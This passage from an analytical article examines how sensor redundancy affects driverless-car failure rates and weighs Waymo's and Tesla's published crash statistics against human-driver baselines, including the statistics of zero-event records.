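Even a correlation of 0.01 makes joint failures about a hundred times as common, because when one system fails, the other also fails about 1 per cent of the time instead of 0.01 per cent.

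Bad weather that affects both systems is enough to produce such a correlation. Suppose visibility is very poor in one case out of 1,000, and each system fails 3 per cent of the time in those cases and 7 times in 100,000 in all others. Each still fails about once in 10,000 cases overall, but both now fail together about once in 1.1 million cases, even if their failures are otherwise unrelated. If the second system were a radar that failed once in 10,000 cases in any weather, both would fail together only once in 100 million. The most useful sensor to add to a camera is therefore one with different weaknesses, even if it is no more reliable.

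Mobileye relies on this reasoning for its robotaxi's separate camera and lidar-radar subsystems, which it calls True Redundancy. One appeal of the design is that it could reduce testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 million cases, a company needs about 300 million cases without a failure. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 cases, the company needs only about 30,000. If the subsystems fail independently, Mobileye can test each to the easier standard and multiply their failure rates.

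The multiplication applies only to missed obstacles. If the car brakes whenever either subsystem reports an obstacle, their false alarms add up, so two subsystems that each raise a false alarm once in 10,000 cases produce nearly two in 10,000. With a third independent subsystem, the car could brake only when at least two of the three report an obstacle. Both kinds of error would then be rare, at about 3 in 100 million, but the third subsystem would need its own sensors and software.

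The main objection is that real subsystems have more causes of failure in common than the weather. A parked van hides a pedestrian from both the cameras and the lidar, since both need a clear line of sight and view the road from nearly the same place. If the camera network learned from lidar labels, a mistake in the labels affects both. An object missing from one subsystem's training data is probably missing from the other's. And if both feed the same planning program, that program can wrongly assume that a lorry about to pull out will wait, even though both subsystems detected it.

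Ordinary sensor fusion shares even more, because one network interprets all the sensors. Unlike separate systems, that network can combine evidence from a camera and a lidar that would be too weak to act on separately. But a flaw in the network affects every sensor at once, so multiplying the failure rates of the camera, lidar and radar doesn't give the failure rate of the car.

Nobody can calculate the correlation from the design, so a company has to measure it. The most direct way is to run both subsystems on the same drives and count how often the other subsystem fails when the cameras do. Showing that this happens in fewer than 1 per cent of camera failures takes about 300 camera failures with no joint failure. If the cameras fail in one case in 10,000, collecting that many failures takes about 3 million cases, a hundred times as many as each subsystem needs on its own. Those cases have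 to include the fog, dust and low sun in which joint failures are most likely.

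## What the road record shows

Miles on public roads with nobody at the wheel are the most direct evidence of how well a driverless system works. Waymo had driven 271.3 million such miles by the end of June 2026. Tesla had driven about 3.1 million by mid-October, so luck could explain much more of its record than of Waymo's.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

About 242 million of Waymo's miles were driven in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside estimated rates for human drivers over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are based on those figures and include crashes that other drivers caused.

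| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers (estimate) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Crash that set off an airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Crash with any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

With only three serious crashes, chance could have affected the result, but even allowing for that, the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 per cent.

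The human figures start from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes on ordinary streets, excluding freeways. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the human total would be about 700, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are. Waymo also weights the human crash data towards the districts where its taxis drive most. This weighting can change the result a good deal, because some streets are far more dangerous than others. Waymo estimates the human injury rate at 6.7 crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.0 in Phoenix.

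An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), came to a similar conclusion. It used crash reports that driverless-car companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary person would have reported to the police, which were 22 per cent of the 736. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The results varied widely by city, from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

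*More On Robotaxis* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) collects objections from researchers who remain unconvinced. Henry Liu, a professor who studies self-driving technology, points out that Waymo controls which data it releases and has mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University notes that Waymo's cars run empty for about half their miles in California, so there are fewer people in them to injure. That probably makes the reduction in injuries look larger than it is, but airbags usually go off whether or not a car carries passengers, and the reduction in airbag deployments is just as large.

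Waymo's record is still too short to show whether its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. In its first 127 million miles, Waymo was involved in two fatal crashes, neither of which it directly caused. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each death, so human drivers would have had about 1.6 deaths over the same distance, and the difference is too small to be meaningful. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles. Human drivers would have about 25 deaths over that distance, so 16 or fewer would be good evidence that Waymo was safer.

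Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 93 per cent fewer with pedestrians, but only 48 per cent fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. These rear-end crashes account for 88 of its 183 injury crashes. An airbag went off in at least one vehicle in 80 crashes, but in the Waymo itself in only about 13. Probably the other car usually ran into the Waymo, and better sensors on the Waymo would rarely have prevented that.

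### No events in 380,000 miles

On 22 July 2026, Elluswamy told investors that Tesla's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). According to a columnist quoted in DSHR's Blog, Elluswamy took this to validate the cameras-only approach.

If a car has λ events per mile on average, the chance that it has none in M miles is

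P(0) = e^(−λM)

This chance falls to 5 per cent when λM is about 3, so a record of no events in M miles is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a rate as high as 3/M. For Tesla's 380,000 miles, that upper limit is one event per 127,000 miles. By one estimate, human drivers crash about once every 200,000 miles, including unreported crashes, so Tesla's record did not rule out that its cars crashed more often than human drivers.

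The table shows how likely a human driver was to match Tesla's record, and how far a car must drive without an event to show that it beats human drivers. The rates for injuries and airbag deployments are Waymo's estimates for Austin, and the other two are national.

| Event | Human drivers have one every | Chance of none in 380,000 miles | Event-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash, reported or not | 200,000 miles | 15% | 600,000 |
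| Crash with an injury | 308,000 miles | 29% | 920,000 |
| Crash that sets off an airbag | 431,000 miles | 41% | 1.3 million |
| Crash with a serious injury | 5.9 million miles | 94% | 18 million |
| Death | 80 million miles | 99.5% | 240 million |

The website Live in the Future did the same calculation and got a 34.8 per cent chance, which corresponds to one event per 360,000 miles. Each event increases the distance required. With one injury crash, Tesla would need about 1.5 million miles instead of 920,000 to show that it beats human drivers in Austin.

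Showing that a car is as safe as Waymo's is much harder than showing that it is safer than the average driver. Waymo has had three serious crashes in 271 million miles, so a rival with no serious crashes would have to drive about 271 million miles to show with the same confidence that its rate was no higher.

### Tesla's driverless miles since July

Tesla announced its millionth unsupervised robotaxi mile on 3 September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). It published its first robotaxi safety report on 22 October. A brief on the Chinese site DoNews, labelled as AI-generated, gives the total as 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) by 18 October. Tesla reported no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, and estimated from police data that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag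 crashes.

If those figures are right, they are good evidence that Tesla's taxis injure people less often than average drivers do. If the taxis had injury crashes at the human rate, they would be expected to have had nine, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 8,000. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that their true rate is at most a third of the human one. This is much stronger evidence than the July result.

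The federal crash reports are less favourable. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a blog critical of Tesla, counted 24 driverless crashes from May to September, one of which put someone in hospital. That is hard to reconcile with Tesla's claim of no injuries. Tesla may have excluded the crash because of how it defines its terms, but the discrepancy casts doubt on its reporting. It matters less for the comparison with human drivers, because one injury crash is still far fewer than the nine they would have had on average. Motorhead also counted nine crashes between May and July, so Elluswamy's "zero notable incidents" most likely left out several minor ones.

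The blog's data, however, don't fully support its title. Tesla's taxis had driven nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, so 24 crashes is one per 83,000 miles. The IIHS figures imply that people have a police-reportable crash about every 250,000 miles in the cities studied. If all 24 Tesla crashes were police-reportable, its taxis had such crashes three times as often as people. If only 22 per cent were, as in the IIHS study, they had them about a third less often. The share may be higher now, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many trivial crashes in 2025.

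Tesla's robotaxis have had 43 crashes, 19 of them with safety monitors on board. In five of the 43, a remote operator was driving. In four of those five, the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself before the operator took over. These five crashes reveal little about how well the network drives, but they show that it sometimes gets stuck and needs a person to take over.

On 2 December, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous robotaxi miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not say whether the total includes supervised miles. It probably does, since Tesla would otherwise have had to average about 1.1 million miles a week after mid-October, nearly twice its best week until then.

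### Miles with a human in reserve

Tesla has far more data from private cars running Full Self-Driving under a driver's supervision. It reports the average distance between major collisions, roughly those that set off an airbag, and compares it with the same figure for three other groups (Teslarati; Drive Tesla Canada, *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, 2026).

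| Group | Miles per major collision | Weakness as a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Teslas using supervised FSD | 5.3 million | |
| Teslas driven manually with active safety features | 2.2 million | Drivers choose when and where to use FSD |
| Teslas driven manually without those features | 855,000 | Cars made before 2014 |
| Average American vehicle | 660,000 | Older cars and a different definition of a crash |

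The eightfold advantage over the average American vehicle is the least reliable of Tesla's comparisons. Tesla says it calculates the average by dividing all miles driven in the country by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one car had to be towed. A letter from Senator Markey's office (2026) objects that many such crashes set off no airbag, so the human side of the comparison includes milder crashes. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, adds that the average American car is more than 12 years old and may lack modern safety features. A Reuters investigation found that the methodology inflated Tesla's advantage about threefold, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats*. Correcting for that would reduce the advantage to about 2.7, close to the factor of 2.4 Tesla finds against its own manually driven cars with active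 safety features.

The factor of 2.4 is more credible, because the same company measured crashes in the same way in similar cars. In Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, FSD's advantage ranges from 69 per cent fewer major collisions on main roads to 40 per cent fewer on local streets. But Tesla acknowledges that it cannot adjust the figures for weather, traffic, lighting or time of day. If drivers tend to take over in fog and low sun, FSD drives the easier miles, and the comparison leaves out the conditions that matter most to the argument about cameras.

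EVWire (2026) reports that FSD had no collisions in 26 million motorway miles in five European countries between April and July, while manually driven Teslas had 88 in 267 million. At the manual rate, FSD would have had eight or nine, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 5,000. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but drivers may have used FSD on easier miles.

None of these figures measures how the car would do alone, because drivers catch some of its errors. Suppose the software makes an error that would cause a major collision once in 100,000 miles, and the driver catches 98 per cent of these errors. The car then has a major collision once in 5 million miles. The rate would be the same if the software made such an error once in a million miles and the driver caught only 80 per cent. The two systems would have the same record under supervision, but without a driver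 the first would crash ten times as often as the second.

Tesla's crash count may also omit some software failures. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the five seconds before it, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. The longer window includes more crashes in which the driver took over from a car already in trouble. Markey's office adds that Tesla may receive no data from a crash severe enough to destroy the car's communications.

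### Why Tesla against Waymo is not a test of sensors

Musk has compared the 438,000 driverless miles that Tesla's taxis drove in Austin in the week ending 18 October with Waymo's weekly average of 406,000 there, and said the race "was never a real contest". *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) points out that Waymo's figure dates from the spring, when Waymo drove 3.9 million miles a week nationwide, against 558,000 in Tesla's best week. Mileage measures the size of a service, not how well its sensors work.

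Comparing crash rates would not isolate the sensors either, because the services differ in many other ways.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Eight cameras |
| Maps | Detailed maps of the streets it serves | Route instructions |
| Software | A separate system checks each planned path | One network turns video into driving commands |
| Remote staff | Advise the car | Also drive it at times |
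| Hours | Day and night | 6 a.m. to midnight |
| Main locations | Arizona, California, Texas, Georgia | Texas and Florida |

Any of these could change the crash rate. Waymo says its maps are especially helpful in poor visibility, so a Waymo that drives well in fog may do so partly because of the map. The separate check can reject a dangerous plan that came from bad judgement instead of bad sensing. Tesla's shorter hours keep its cars off the road during the darkest part of the night. Waymo's lower speeds on many streets reduce the distance at which any sensor has to detect an obstacle.

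Tesla's driverless cars have not yet driven enough miles to show whether they are safer than Waymo's. Their one injury crash in 2 million miles is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.01 and 2.8 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.67, so Tesla's cars could be far safer than Waymo's or up to about four times as dangerous.

### The same car with and without radar

Tesla's removal of radar in 2021 created a better experiment, because Model 3s built a few months apart had different sensors but almost the same bodies, brakes and buyers. The IIHS soon tested the version without radar in its standard braking trials, and the car earned back the safety award it had lost. But those trials use clear conditions and speeds up to 25 miles per hour, where a camera has little trouble detecting the back of a car.

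No one appears to have published crash rates for the two versions. Tesla could calculate them, and the number of crashes it would need follows from a standard formula. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that one group's crash rate is r times the other's, each group needs about

n = 15.7/(ln r)²

crashes. If removing radar changed the rate by 10 per cent, Tesla would need about 1,400 major crashes per group. At one per 2.2 million miles, that is some 3 billion miles, or a year's driving by about 260,000 cars. Tesla sold enough cars to make this feasible, though it also changed the software during that time, and it reportedly turned off radar in many older cars later.

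However, radar should matter mainly in fog, dust and glare. If 3 per cent of major crashes happened in such conditions and radar prevented half of them, the overall rate would change by only 1.5 per cent. To detect that difference, each group would need nearly 70,000 crashes, or about 150 billion miles. Tesla's manually driven American fleet covers about 30 billion miles a year, so even a large benefit in poor visibility would not show up in the overall rate. The comparison has to examine crashes in poor visibility separately, which Tesla says its fleet data do not currently allow.

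### The Dongchedi test

In July 2025 the Chinese car platform Dongchedi tested the driver-assistance systems of 36 cars, many with lidar, on the same hazards. It staged nine hazards in city traffic and six on a motorway. The motorway hazards included a crashed vehicle that came into view only when the car ahead swerved, a construction site and a dummy wild boar. Tesla's Model 3 and Model X each passed five of the six motorway tests. The Aito M9 and BYD's Denza Z9GT, which both have lidar, each passed three.

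The result supports Elluswamy's view, since camera-only cars beat rivals whose lidar should have easily detected a stopped vehicle. Those rivals probably had the measurements and failed to use them. Luck is a poor explanation. A car with an even chance of passing each hazard would have an 11 per cent chance of passing at least five of six, and two such cars would have about a 1 per cent chance of both doing so. However, the two Teslas ran similar software, so their results are not fully independent.

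The test is a weak comparison of sensors. Each car seems to have had only one attempt at each hazard, so small differences in speed or the timing of other vehicles could decide the result. The brands also differed in software, computing power and how early they brake. The test left out fog and low sun, where lidar and radar should help most. Like the simulator results, it suggests that as long as all the systems still fail often, better software can matter more than an extra sensor.

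### School buses and floodwater

Waymo's cars have made mistakes that their extra sensors did not prevent. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Austin's school district counted at least 19 times in the autumn of 2025 when a Waymo illegally passed a school bus. Waymo recalled its software in December to correct this, but the district reported more cases afterwards. In a similar case in Atlanta, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it while children were getting off.

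The Atlanta car stopped for the bus, so it had clearly detected it, and its mistake was in deciding how long to wait. Cars without lidar have made the same mistake. Former Tesla employees who labelled training videos described Teslas passing a school bus with its stop arm out, according to Senator Markey's office. The letter also cites a report that five Waymos blocked emergency crews during a shooting. Neither company's crash rates include such cases unless the car hits something.

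Waymo's taxis have also driven into flooded roads, where it is harder to separate sensing problems from errors of judgement. Still water, like a wet road, returns few lidar echoes. Radar detects the water's surface but not its depth, and a camera may record only a reflection of the sky. The car can work out the depth from a detailed map. If the map shows that the road dips 0.6 metres below the water's edge, the water is 0.6 metres deep at the lowest point, because its surface is level. The car has to recognise the water and make that inference, or stop when it is unsure.

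### Has the curve levelled off?

Dolgov claims that camera-only safety stops improving too early. Testing this requires crash rates for a camera-only car that drives alone, over enough miles to show whether the rates are still improving. Tesla's robotaxis haven't driven enough miles. By rough interpolation between Tesla's announcements, they had nine crashes in about 430,000 miles in August and six in about a million in September. The rate improved from one crash per 50,000 miles to one per 170,000, but a few more or fewer crashes would change these figures substantially.

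The supervised cars have driven many more miles and may have stopped improving. Motorhead's counts imply that crashes with airbag deployments in Teslas using driver assistance rose about 2.7-fold in a year, to 950 in the first nine months of 2026. Teslarati projects that FSD mileage will rise about 2.4-fold this year. But the crash count includes Autopilot while the mileage does not, and drivers who trust the system more may watch the road less, so a rising crash rate would not show that the cameras had reached their limit.

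Even when safety gains level off, the sensors may not be the reason. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 80 per cent after 127 million miles, according to Fortune (2026), and 82 per cent after 220 million, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). It was still 82 per cent after 271 million. These are running totals, which change slowly, but the figure would level off anyway if most of the remaining crashes were other drivers running into Waymos. The reduction in serious crashes, where there is more room to improve, rose from 91 to 94 to 95 per cent at the same three points.

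A useful test of a camera-only car would report its crashes and miles driven for each type of light and weather. NHTSA is investigating nine crashes in poor visibility, but there is no matching figure for miles driven. Suppose that 1 per cent of a robotaxi's driving is in fog, dust or strong glare. Tesla's robotaxis would need to drive about 920,000 miles in those conditions without an injury crash to show that their injury-crash rate there is lower than the rate for people in Austin overall. That would require 92 million miles of driving in total, which would take more than three years at the pace of Tesla's best week in October.
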